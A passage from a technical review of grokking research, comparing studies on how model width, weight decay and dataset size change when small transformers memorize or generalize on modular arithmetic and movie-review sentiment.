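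The effect of width can depend on the scaling rule. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compares image classifiers of several widths under maximal-update scaling and neural-tangent scaling, a rule that makes infinitely wide networks completely lazy. Under neural-tangent scaling, wider networks trained more slowly and performed worse because their features changed less. Under maximal-update scaling, networks of different widths behaved much alike. The experiment did not involve grokking or include the standard scaling that most practitioners use.

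Real networks under standard scaling are less lazy than infinite-width theory predicts. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) notes that networks of ordinary width begin to deviate from the lazy approximation within a few steps, especially with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that such networks learn features because their width is finite and because practitioners use larger learning rates than the theory allows.

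On this reasoning, a wider network should generalize later if width makes it lazier, and at about the same time if the scaling rule holds feature change constant. Kataria found that wider networks generalized sooner, as did Song and Ye. The way they set the learning rate may explain this. Kataria used the same four rates at every width, and Song and Ye used 0.001 throughout. Both studies trained with AdamW, which keeps the typical change in each weight close to the learning rate, however small the gradient. A unit in a wider network adds up more of these changes, so its output moves further in each step. Greater width may therefore have acted partly like a higher learning rate, although neither study tested this.

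Repeating the comparison under maximal-update scaling would help separate the two effects. *Spectral Reach* (2026) uses this design for image classifiers, with five widths from 96 to 384 and a learning rate tuned at one of them. The main grokking studies do not use it. Kataria, like Song and Ye, varied width without comparing scaling rules. Kumar and colleagues varied the output scale, and on width they noted only that networks grok across a wide range.

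### Why do two studies disagree about the size of the effect?

Song and Ye found that generalization time in their small transformers was proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −1.11. At modulus 113, doubling the width from 40 to 80 raises the parameter count from about 61,000 to 224,000, so their law predicts generalization in about 4.3 times fewer epochs. Kataria's law gives a factor of 1.2 for any doubling.

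The two laws also imply different changes in total computation. If computation per epoch is proportional to the parameter count, Song and Ye's wider network uses about 3.7 times as much per epoch as the narrower one but needs 4.3 times fewer epochs, so it uses about 13% less in total, whereas Kataria's uses about three times as much.

The experiments differ in many ways:

| | Kataria | Song and Ye |
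|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers, no attention | Two-layer transformer with normalization |
| Widths in the fit | 128, 256, 512 | Roughly 20 to 105 |
| Tasks | Addition mod 113, division mod 97 | Division, ten moduli from 97 to 139 |
| Training fraction | 0.3 to 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1 |
| Examples per step | All | 512 |
| Dropout | None reported | 0.2 |
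| Held-out threshold | 95% | 99% |
| Runs per configuration | 1 | 10 |

A few of these differences can be ruled out. Song and Ye counted epochs and Kataria counted steps, but for a given training set the number of steps per epoch is the same at every width, so the unit does not affect the comparison. The accuracy threshold does not explain the gap either, because at Song and Ye's threshold of 99%, Kataria's exponent is even weaker, at −0.19. Song and Ye also dropped 212 runs that did not generalize within 5,000 epochs, but this does not seem to account for their steeper law. Most of these runs were probably narrow networks, in which case dropping them made narrow networks look faster than they were and flattened the law.

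The disagreement seems to be specific to size, since the studies agree much better about weight decay. Song and Ye found that generalization time scaled as weight decay to the power −0.51, close to Kataria's −0.64.

The range of widths is one plausible cause. The widest network in Song and Ye's fit was narrower than Kataria's narrowest, although the parameter counts overlap. Some of Song and Ye's transformers were close to the smallest that could learn the task, and extra width may help such networks more than it helps those with capacity to spare. In further experiments with widths of up to 1,000, Song and Ye found that training slowed again in the widest networks. A law fitted only to narrow networks would not reflect this slowdown, and one fitted across the point where the benefit of width fades would have a weaker exponent.

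The learning rate could also contribute to the gap. Song and Ye used a rate of 0.001, the lowest that Kataria tried. If Kataria's interaction equation is correct, and under the same assumption about logarithms as before, Kataria's width exponent at that rate and a weight decay of 1 would be about −1.0. That would close part of the gap with Song and Ye's transformers, whose generalization time fell roughly as width to the power −2. If Kataria's verbal interpretation is correct instead, matching the settings would widen the gap.

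Normalization, dropout and batch size are also possible causes. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalization changed how grokking time depends on the weight norm, so it might also change how that time depends on width. Theory is little help in choosing between these explanations, because the simplified models that Song and Ye built to explain their law do not reproduce the law's dependence on model size.

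## At what model size does generalization start to lag behind memorization?

Widening a network usually shortens both its memorization time and its generalization time. If memorization speeds up more, as in case A of the toy example, then beyond some size the network memorizes first and generalizes late. Song and Ye measured both times over a range of widths to find this crossover size. Generalization started to lag near that size, in networks about a third smaller.

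### Grokking across model sizes

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, describe a neural network as a collection of patterns, each of which classifies some of the examples correctly. In their model, the share of training examples that a pattern gets right follows an S-shaped curve:

share(t) = m / (1 + e^(−s(t − h)))

Here t is training time, m is the highest share the pattern can reach, s is its learning speed and h is the time at which it reaches half of m. Each pattern also has a fixed probability of working on new examples.

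Three patterns are enough to produce grokking. The first is a rule of thumb that the network learns quickly. The second takes somewhat longer to learn, and it fits the training examples but fails on new ones. The third is slow to learn but generalizes well, and training eventually favors it. Davies and colleagues turned grokking into double descent, in which held-out accuracy rises, falls and rises again, by changing only how many examples the first and third patterns can get right.

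They also found a rule of thumb in a real network learning to divide modulo 97. Early in training, the network learned that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifted held-out accuracy above chance. Accuracy on the other held-out examples then fell below chance as the network memorized, probably because each answer occurs only once in any column of the division table, so the answers memorized for a column were wrong for every held-out cell in it.

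Davies and colleagues suggested that enlarging a network has much the same effect as training it for longer. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers of many widths on the same division task for 400,000 steps. As width increased, held-out error fell, rose steeply around the width at which the networks began to fit the training data, then fell again. This was the first demonstration of grokking with increasing model size instead of more training steps.

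The experiment does not show whether memorization or generalization gains more from size. If larger networks learned everything in fewer steps, then after a fixed number of steps the narrowest would have learned little, wider ones would have memorized, and the widest would have generalized. This is roughly what happened. Calling one pattern slower than another also explains little unless the theory predicts how the speed of each depends on size.

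### Measuring both times at every width

Song and Ye trained their two-layer transformers on half of the division table for each of ten primes from 97 to 139. Every network had a single attention head, so the parameter count P depended only on the width d and the prime p:

P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d

The first term counts the weights inside the layers, and the second counts mostly the embeddings and output weights. For each prime and width, they planned ten runs of up to 5,000 epochs. The runs had different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the choice of training examples.

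The random-label data used to measure T_mem are an imperfect match for the real task because their inputs were also random, so most did not have the form of a division problem. Two datasets with the same number of bits may not be equally hard to fit.

T_mem and T_gen are averages over the runs that reached 99% accuracy within the limit. Song and Ye instead measured the generalization delay as the shortest among the ten seeds, so a width counts as delayed only if all ten runs had a delay. They defined the onset as the smallest delayed network, provided that at every smaller width at least one seed had no delay.

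Their networks fell into three regimes by width. The narrowest could not fit the training data. Wider networks reached high accuracy on training and held-out examples together. In the widest networks, training accuracy rose first and held-out accuracy followed. Some networks in the middle regime could have memorized the whole training set, so the capacity to memorize was not enough to produce a delay.

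### The fitted laws

The fitted law for memorization uses the capacity fraction f, which for this task is

f = K / (C × P), with K = ½ p(p − 1) log₂(p + 2)

Here K is the number of bits needed to memorize random labels for half the table, and C is the capacity per parameter. Song and Ye measured C by training networks of six widths, from 10 to 22, on random datasets of eight sizes. The maximum a network stored rose by 0.785 bits per added parameter.

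That is far below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues report, and also below the 2.16 bits in an earlier version of the paper, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*. The later capacity runs used dropout and the earlier ones did not, which probably explains most of the drop. The change does not affect the predicted crossover, because a smaller C makes every f larger and the fitted exponent shrinks to compensate.

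When Song and Ye plotted memorization time against f, the curves for different primes fell roughly on top of one another. They fitted these two laws, with times in epochs:

T_mem ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

According to these laws, doubling the parameter count always cuts generalization time by a factor of about 2.2. The effect on memorization time depends on how full the network is (f). A doubling that lowers f from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts memorization time by a factor of 22, but one that lowers f from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts it by a factor of only 1.5. Memorization therefore catches up with generalization while the network is still fairly full, and adding parameters speeds it up only a little once the network is mostly empty.

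The paper also gives a second memorization law:

T_mem ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

This one describes all 335 combinations of prime and width for which at least one run finished memorizing. The first law uses only the 70 combinations with f of at least 0.22, a cutoff that Song and Ye carried over from the earlier version. They need two laws because no single exponential fits the whole range well. Some extra runs at prime 113 show where each law fails:

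| Capacity fraction | Measured epochs | First law | Wider law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 17 (average of two runs) | 5 | 18 |
| 0.378 | 814 (average of two runs) | 1,030 | 800 |
| 0.486 | 10,416 and 11,724 | 5,500 | 2,700 |

The wider law is more accurate in networks with spare capacity, and the first law is more accurate in fuller ones, but both underestimate memorization time when f is close to one half. At f = 0.56 and 0.60, none of the extra runs finished memorizing in 30,000 epochs. The averages behind the first law also leave out 966 runs that did not memorize within the 5,000-epoch limit, more than the 674 that did, so memorization in the fullest networks is slower than the fitted law predicts.

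Song and Ye offer a possible reason for the exponential. Suppose that each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the weights can move. On average, an update then keeps a share 1 − c/P of its squared length after each example, and after n examples it keeps

(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If progress slows in the same proportion, memorization time grows exponentially with n/P, which is proportional to f for a given prime. Setting c to one less than the number of possible labels gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4 for the ten primes, close to the fitted 11.1 and 15.5. But the agreement is weak evidence, because they chose this value after seeing the data and did not measure c.

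### An example with prime 113

For prime 113, half the table has 6,328 examples. A random label has 115 possible values and so carries about 6.85 bits, which means memorizing the whole set takes about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, that requires a network with about 55,000 parameters, or a width of 38.

All the times in this table are outputs of the fitted laws, not measurements:

| Width | Parameters | Capacity fraction | T_mem, first law | T_mem, wider law | T_gen |
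|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 146,000 | 0.378 | 1,030 | 800 | 175 |
| 90 | 280,000 | 0.197 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| 128 | 554,000 | 0.100 | 14 | 36 | 40 |

Under the first memorization law, the network generalizes long before it could memorize at width 64, but memorizes first at widths 90 and 128. The two predicted times are equal at a width of about 83, or roughly 240,000 parameters. Under the wider memorization law, they are equal at about 380,000 parameters. The values for widths 90 and 128 are extrapolations, because both widths lie outside the range of capacity fractions used to fit the first memorization law and the generalization law.

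Real delays began at smaller widths than either figure. At widths 62, 64 and 66, all ten seeds had a delay, though the shortest was only two or three epochs. At width 64, the network takes about 800 to 1,000 epochs to fit random labels but only about 175 to learn to divide, so it is unlikely to have memorized the table before it generalized. It more likely learned much of the rule, memorized some of the remaining training examples and got the corresponding held-out examples right a few epochs later.

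On a real task, a network can raise its training accuracy by both learning the rule and memorizing examples, so it can reach 99% well before the memorization time estimated from random labels. The same mixing affects T_gen, which is a problem for the idea of a race between two separate processes.

In one run at width 128, which Song and Ye checked every five epochs, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and held-out accuracy did so at epoch 95. The laws correctly predicted that memorization would come first, but the network took more than twice as long to generalize as the predicted 40 epochs.

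### Does the crossover predict when delays begin?

To test the idea across ten primes, Song and Ye located the crossover on the measured curves, without using the fitted laws. Primes with a larger crossover size almost always had a larger onset, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

The delay typically began at a model size about 32% below the crossover size, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sizes were equal. The gap depends on the accuracy thresholds. When Song and Ye raised the held-out threshold for the delay from 98% to 99%, the onset was about 51% below the crossover, and they could identify the onset for only nine primes.

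They have not explained the gap. Requiring a delay in all ten seeds and using a looser held-out threshold can only push the onset to larger networks, so both choices make the gap look smaller. A mixture of rule learning and memorization would produce a gap in the observed direction, but they did not test this.

A high rank correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger prime means more data, and almost any sensible estimate of the required size will grow with the amount of data. Song and Ye therefore compared the crossover with a simpler predictor, the smallest parameter count at which the network could store the training set. Adding the crossover size to a regression that already included this count substantially improved the fit (p < 0.00001), and adding it to a regression on the prime itself also helped.

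These tests have only ten data points, and the predictor shares data with the outcome. Song and Ye took T_gen and the delay from the same runs, so unusual runs at one prime could shift both the crossover and the onset. The random-label runs are separate, which removes only part of the overlap. The evidence favors relative speed over capacity alone as a predictor for this task, but less decisively than the p-value suggests.

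### Why larger primes need larger networks

The onset grew roughly as the prime to the power 3.1, whereas the number of bits to memorize grows only as about its 2.2 power. The fitted laws suggest that the onset grows faster because a larger table takes more room, so the network has to be wider to memorize it in the same time. But a wider network also generalizes sooner, so memorization has to speed up further to finish first, which takes even more width.

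Enlarging the table without enlarging the network should therefore shrink the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in transformers of width 128 trained on modular addition. When the modulus was raised from 53 to 127, the networks memorized the training data later, at step 1,086 instead of 250, but generalized earlier, at step 1,671 instead of 2,336, so the delay shrank from 2,086 steps to 585.

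Truong and colleagues attribute the change to the size of the weights. Like Liu and colleagues, they equate the delay with the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. At larger moduli, the memorizing solution had smaller weights and the generalizing solution had larger ones, so weight decay had less shrinking to do. Over 49 runs, the delay predicted from the weights correlated with the measured delay at 0.91.

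The two explanations are compatible, since slower memorization gives weight decay more time to act before the network fits the training data. In a separate set of ten runs at modulus 97, the run that memorized last also had the smallest weights when it did so. The experiment that varied the modulus does not show which quantity matters more, because the modulus changed both.

### The critical prime

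If the fitted laws held at every size, generalization would stop lagging behind memorization in large enough networks, because the fitted memorization time never drops below 2.94 epochs while the fitted generalization time keeps falling toward zero. For a large enough prime, memorization would be slower than generalization at every network size.

To find that prime, set the two laws equal, take logarithms and write x for 15.5f. The result is

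x − 1.11 ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects everything that depends on the prime and falls as the prime grows. The left side is smallest at x = 1.11, where it equals about 0.99. As long as R(p) is above 0.99, there are two solutions. At the smaller network size memorization overtakes generalization, and at the larger one generalization overtakes it again. As p grows, the two sizes move together, and they meet at p ≈ 168 and about 1.8 million parameters. Above that prime there is no crossover at all. Resampling the primes gave a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

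Song and Ye then looked for delays at larger primes, again with ten seeds per width. All ten seeds still had a delay at three widths for prime 173 and at one width each for 181 and 191. They found no such width for 193, 197 or 199. The region with consistent delays shrank as the prime grew, but it did not end at 168.

The experiments at 197 covered eighteen widths from 52 to 556, or about 110,000 to 10 million parameters. Extrapolating the earlier onsets with a simple power law puts the onset at about 810,000 parameters, well inside this range, but every width had at least one seed without a delay. This is evidence for the fitted laws over a simple power law.

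At 197, 31 of the 177 scorable individual runs still had delays of one to six epochs, all at widths of 188 or more. In the runs added at width 316, eight seeds had a delay of one or two epochs and two had none. Ten seeds therefore put this width in the "no delay" group, but a separate study with five seeds recorded an onset at the corresponding size of about 3.3 million parameters. Whether delays disappear at 197 depends on the number of seeds.

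The number of seeds matters less elsewhere. Using the same five seeds for every combination of prime and width changed the classification of 76 of the 1,736 combinations. But under the all-seed measure, adding seeds can only turn a delayed width into one without a consistent delay, so the measure is poorly suited to showing that delays have stopped.

Direct measurements also contradict the predicted critical prime. Song and Ye timed memorization and generalization at eleven primes from 149 to 197 and found a crossover at every one. For primes up to 167, the fitted laws predicted the crossover size to within a factor of 1.24. From 173 on, the laws predicted no crossover, but the measured curves still met. For 197, they didn't meet until about 12 million parameters, and that estimate is considerably uncertain. At 77 of the 106 model sizes across all eleven primes, comparing the two average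 times correctly indicated whether every seed had a delay.

The figure of 168 is also uncertain because the two fitted laws meet there at a capacity fraction of 0.07, far below the fitted range, which starts at 0.22. In networks with that much spare capacity, memorization takes longer than the first law predicts. Replacing only that law with the wider memorization law would lower the critical prime to about 117, but all ten seeds had delays at several widths for 127 and 139.

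The general mechanism has better support than the exact cutoff. Training on a smaller share of the table leaves less to memorize, so delays should return at 197, and they did. When Song and Ye trained with five seeds, delays began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%.

The upper crossover, the model size beyond which generalization should no longer lag behind memorization, remains hypothetical. Some very wide networks showed no delay in at least one seed, but their average delay was not zero. For example, at prime 149 and width 1,000, the delay averaged 36 epochs across five seeds.

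### What happens under other training settings?

A crossover size measured with one set of training settings does not carry over to another. Song and Ye repeated the comparison while changing one setting at a time, with four or five seeds per width. In many cases they could not locate both the crossover and the onset, often because some small networks never finished training. The settings with at least three usable primes gave these results:

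| Setting | Primes with both sizes located | Typical gap between onset and crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 10 of 10 | 32% below |
| Weight decay 0.3 instead of 1 | 6 of 6 | 60% below |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 3 of 6 | 63% below |
| Weight decay 0.03 | 4 of 6 | 66% below |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 3 of 6 | 78% below |
| Learning rate 0.0003 instead of 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 23% below |
| Training on 40% of the table | 5 of 5 | 40% below |
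| Training on 30% of the table | 5 of 5 | 55% below |
| Addition | 5 of 5 | 59% below |
| Multiplication | 5 of 5 | 60% below |

In most of these settings, primes with larger crossovers still tended to have larger onsets. The rank correlation was at least 0.9 in every setting except weight decay 0.01, where it was 0.5 across only three primes. But the gap varied widely, so a researcher would have to measure some onsets under a new setting before using the crossover to predict others.

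In some of these tests, the crossover also no longer had a detectable advantage over simpler predictors. For weight decay, adding the crossover to a regression that already included the prime and the decay strength did not detectably improve it. When Song and Ye compared addition or multiplication with division, the crossover did not detectably improve on the capacity-based size. Each of those comparisons had only six usable cases, too few to rule out a benefit.

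Coverage was worse when the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights varied. Both sizes could be located in only 6 of 25 cases across the full range of learning rates, four of them at 0.0003, and in 5 of 15 cases across the starting-weight scales. Runs that varied depth yielded only two usable cases. These results neither confirm nor refute the crossover account when these settings change.

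Batch size probably also affects the crossover. In a separate analysis, replacing small batches with the full training set at every step lowered the exponent in the memorization law from about 17.6 to 7.2. Memorization time would then depend much less on network size, which could move the crossover considerably. Many grokking experiments, including Kataria's, use the full training set at every step, so the crossover sizes that Song and Ye measured with batches of 512 may not apply to them.

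## Can model size stop a network from leaving the memorizing solution?

In case C of the toy example, the network memorizes the table and never generalizes, even late. Researchers have found real networks that appear to do the same. Model size affects which ones do, but two studies found opposite effects. Smaller networks needed more data to leave the memorizing solution on modular addition, while larger networks needed more on movie reviews. It is also unclear whether these networks would have stayed in the memorizing solution forever or would have left it with longer training.

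### Why weight decay favors one solution

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that turn an input into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. One kind memorizes and another computes the rule. The further the correct answer's logit is above the others, the more probability the network gives that answer.

Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers and gives the correct one a logit of z and all the others zero. The probability of the correct answer is e^z / (e^z + 112), which is 57% at z = 5 and 99.5% at z = 10. Larger logits therefore keep reducing the training loss even after every training answer is right. Networks usually produce larger logits by using larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where increasing the weights further would add as much penalty as it removes loss.

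A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Once two circuits fit the training data, weight decay therefore strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

The two-component simulation described earlier shows how the split works. Running a circuit at strength s requires a norm of c × s^(1/κ), where c is the circuit's cost at strength 1 and κ describes how quickly outputs grow as the weights grow. On training examples the two strengths add up, so training looks for the cheapest way to divide a given total. For κ below 2, minimizing the sum of the squared norms gives

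s_gen / s_mem = (c_mem / c_gen)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2 and made the memorizing circuit half as efficient as the generalizing one, which makes the generalizing circuit 2³ = 8 times as strong at the optimum. The two circuits give different answers on held-out examples, and the stronger one determines the output, so accuracy jumps when the generalizing circuit becomes stronger. When they instead made the generalizing circuit half as efficient as the memorizing one, held-out error never fell, so efficiency alone can produce case C.

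### The critical dataset size

Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, but generalizing does not. The generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for any example added to the set, so it can stay as it is. The memorizing circuit almost always gives a wrong answer for the new example and has to change, which on average takes a larger norm.

With only a handful of examples, memorizing should incur a smaller weight-decay penalty than generalizing. As the dataset grows, it reaches a critical size, D_crit, which Varma and colleagues define as the point where the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient. Below D_crit, weight decay favors the memorizing solution. Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so according to the theory it affects how fast a network switches but not which solution it ends up with.

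Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers of width 128 that added numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible examples. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorization. They trained others on large portions of the real examples to isolate the general rule, and checked that over 95% of these networks' output came from the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had identified. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency varied considerably between random seeds for both kinds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones, so the critical dataset size can differ between runs on the same task.

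The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalized will lose its generalization if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorizing then becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full table, then continued training on a subset of it. When the subset was small enough, held-out accuracy fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They named this ungrokking. Final held-out accuracy dropped sharply over a narrow range of subset sizes, which was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. Difficulty in finding the rule cannot explain this result, since the network had already found it.

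Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong and held-out accuracy should be middling. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs ended at middling accuracy, and many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

The account relies on weight decay, so it does not explain why some networks grok without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

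### Smaller networks needed more data on modular addition

Varma and colleagues did not vary width, so their tests do not show how size affects the threshold. A larger network might make both solutions more efficient, and then only the relative change would matter. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the threshold at seven widths on the same task. They trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 64 on 2,000 to 4,000 examples, in steps of 200, using 11 seeds for each combination of width and dataset size.

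Every network fitted its training data within a few epochs. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect held-out accuracy, while those of width 32 needed about 4,000. Widths in between followed the same trend.

At each width, average accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 examples below this threshold. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a balance between the two circuits, but the averages could also combine runs that generalized with runs that did not. They place the critical size for width 64 at about 3,000 examples, the top of its intermediate range. Defining it as the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient might put it lower. They did not measure efficiency at different widths, so the claim that extra width makes the generalizing circuit more efficient relative to the memorizing one is inferred from accuracy.

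In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues measured how much networks of various sizes could memorize. They trained each network on all 12,769 pairs with random labels and counted how many answers it got right. Larger networks memorized more, and the results varied little between three seeds.

The random labels were the same for a + b and b + a, to match the symmetry of real addition. This probably inflates the measured limit on how many examples a network can memorize. The full table contains only 6,441 different sums if a + b and b + a count as one, so a network that uses the symmetry gets almost two examples right for each sum it stores. In a random sample of 3,000 examples, most sums appear only once, and the network gets about 1.1 examples right per stored sum. It could therefore seem able to memorize up to 1.75 times as many training examples as it can in a real run. Overloading the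 network with the full table could also lower the measured limit, which would offset some of this bias.

The limit also depends on how carefully the experimenter tunes training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds the smallest one-layer transformer that completely memorizes each dataset. Capacity grew exponentially with width, though a power law also fit acceptably for datasets of up to 6,240 examples. With full tuning, some kinds of data needed much narrower networks than others, but this difference disappeared when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned. It is well established that wider networks can memorize more, but Huang and colleagues' exact limit is less certain.

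### Four training regimes

Huang and colleagues combine these two results into a map. Let D be the number of training examples and M the number that a network can memorize. As the network grows, M rises and D_crit falls. Comparing D with both quantities gives four regimes:

| Regime | Condition | Expected course of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | D above M | Memorizes part of the data, then generalizes at least partly | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
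| Pure memorization | D below both M and D_crit | Memorizes everything and stays there | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | D close to D_crit, below M | Memorizes everything, then generalizes partly | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | D above D_crit, below M | Memorizes everything, then generalizes | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

Huang and colleagues call the second regime ungrokking, although these networks never generalized in the first place.

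Progression and grokking can produce similar held-out curves for different reasons. A network in the progression regime cannot memorize all its examples, so its training error stays high until it learns some of the rule. Morris and colleagues proposed much the same mechanism for language models whose training text exceeds their capacity. A grokking network has already fitted its data and switches to the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. The weight norms that Huang and colleagues recorded are consistent with this explanation. As generalization developed, the norm rose at width 8 and fell at width 64. However, across five seeds at width 8, progression did not appear in every run, and some networks developed the rule much faster than others.

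### How the regimes produce double descent

The map shows two changes as a network gets wider while the amount of data stays fixed. At one width, the network becomes able to memorize the whole training set. At another, the critical dataset size falls below the amount of data available.

When data are scarce, networks become wide enough to memorize every training example before they are wide enough for weight decay to favor the rule. Between these two widths, held-out accuracy should be close to zero. Narrower networks do better because they cannot memorize everything, and wider ones do better because their critical size, the number of examples above which weight decay favors the rule, is lower. Held-out accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent.

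When data are plentiful, widening the network brings the critical dataset size, D_crit, below the amount of data before the network can memorize it all. The network therefore doesn't get stuck in the memorizing solution at any width, and accuracy rises steadily as width increases. The pattern changes at the amount of data where the curves for M and D_crit cross.

Huang and colleagues checked this at 15 widths from 4 to 100, again with 11 seeds each:

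| Training examples | Average held-out accuracy as width increases |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, falls to zero between widths 24 and 40, then partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Rises, dips between widths 28 and 36, then rises to near-perfect |
| 4,000 | Rises without a dip |
| 5,000 | Rises without a dip |

With 2,600 examples, widening a very narrow network at first helped it generalize, but widening it more stopped it from generalizing. Widening it further still partly restored generalization.

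Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical size and deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples of (a + b)² modulo 113, average held-out accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which it had not done for ordinary addition. This result fits the map, but they did not separately measure the critical size for the new task.

### Adding a task that has no rule

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues combined 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 randomly labeled subtraction examples, which used a different operation symbol. The network could learn a rule for addition but had to memorize the subtraction answers.

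With the added task, networks had to be much larger to generalize on addition. A network of width 64 could learn addition when trained on it alone, but with both tasks, held-out accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger. Huang and colleagues compare this with abilities that appear in language models only above a certain size.

The exact factor probably reflects the range of sizes tested more than a precise threshold. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. If they had the standard shape, the largest had roughly 1,600 times as many parameters as the smallest, counting embeddings, so the factor of 1,570 covers nearly the whole range. The experiment also changed depth along with width. Huang and colleagues report the best of three runs at each size.

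They suggest that a network must have far more capacity than it needs for memorization before it can devote parameters to the rule. A shortage of storage cannot explain why it would need so much extra capacity. Even the largest mixture had only 9,000 examples, which take about 61,000 bits to memorize. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, fewer than 80,000 parameters could store them, and the largest network here had about 100 million. Doubling the random data also had little effect on the network size at which generalization appeared, which would be surprising if storage were the limit.

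Interference between the tasks is a better explanation. Huang and colleagues divided each feed-forward layer into two parts and sent addition through one and the random subtraction through the other. Much smaller networks then generalized on addition. The researchers imposed this split, so the experiment does not show that large ordinary networks separate the tasks in the same way.

### Larger networks needed more data on movie reviews

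In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report the opposite effect of size. They trained transformers to classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. The full training set had 21,072 reviews, and guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

Ordinary training on such data does not usually produce grokking, so Zhu and colleagues multiplied all the starting weights by 10 and used a weak weight decay of 0.01. A one-layer network of width 128 fitted the training reviews early. Its accuracy on held-out reviews stayed at chance, then jumped to about 87% after about 350,000 steps.

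Zhu and colleagues trained networks with widths from 16 to 256 on 10% to 100% of the reviews. As width increased, held-out accuracy stayed at or below 80% over a larger range of dataset sizes, and accuracy averaged over all dataset sizes fell. Similarly, among networks with two, four and six layers, the deeper ones needed more reviews to generalize well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size increases with model size.

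However, the highest accuracies came from large networks trained on large shares of the data, so extra width hurt accuracy most when there were few reviews to train on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a larger model outperforms a smaller one only once it has enough data.

### Do the two results conflict?

As general statements about size and critical dataset size, the two conclusions contradict each other. The experiments behind them measured different things:

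| | Huang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Sentiment of movie reviews |
| Best possible outcome | An exact rule, near 100% accuracy | Useful patterns, about 87% in the main example |
| Widths | 32 to 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Training examples | 2,000 to 4,000 | About 2,100 to 21,072 |
| Starting weights | No enlargement reported | 10 times the standard size |
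| Threshold | Near-perfect held-out accuracy | 80% held-out accuracy |
| Length of training | Not stated | Not stated for the size comparison |

Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training data and reaches a chosen held-out accuracy, here 80%. They note that Varma and colleagues use the term differently. A network below 80% isn't necessarily in the memorizing solution. In the experiment at width 128, networks trained on too little data to perform well still got about 67% of held-out reviews right, so they had learned something general. A decline in held-out accuracy with width under these conditions could be ordinary overfitting.

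Zhu and colleagues also ran modular addition, at a single width, and their result agrees with Huang and colleagues. Their network of width 128 generalized perfectly with about 2,000 examples but did not reach 50% accuracy with 1,500. Together, the two studies suggest thresholds of about 4,000 examples at width 32, 3,000 at width 64 and 2,000 at width 128. The last figure comes from a different laboratory with its own settings, so the steady decline is only suggestive. Zhu and colleagues' paper reports the opposite trend, but it contains no evidence for that trend on modular addition.

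Width may have hurt on movie reviews because the starting weights were enlarged. Large starting weights tend to make a network lazy, as does extra width under common scaling rules, and a lazy network can need many more examples to generalize. The combined norm of the starting weights also normally grows with width. Truong and colleagues found that a higher norm slowed grokking in their experiments, but they did not test whether a wider network's larger norm has the same effect.

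No study has compared several widths on both tasks with the same starting weights, definition of critical size, and training time. For modular addition with ordinary starting weights, the evidence suggests that the critical size falls as width increases. The movie-review result shows that this trend may not hold for other tasks and settings, but not why.

### What the map leaves out

According to the map, a network should grok if it has room to memorize its data and more data than its critical dataset size. As described earlier, some of the small transformers that Song and Ye trained met both conditions but generalized with no delay. At prime 113, Song and Ye used 6,328 training examples, well above the 4,000 that Huang and colleagues needed at width 32.

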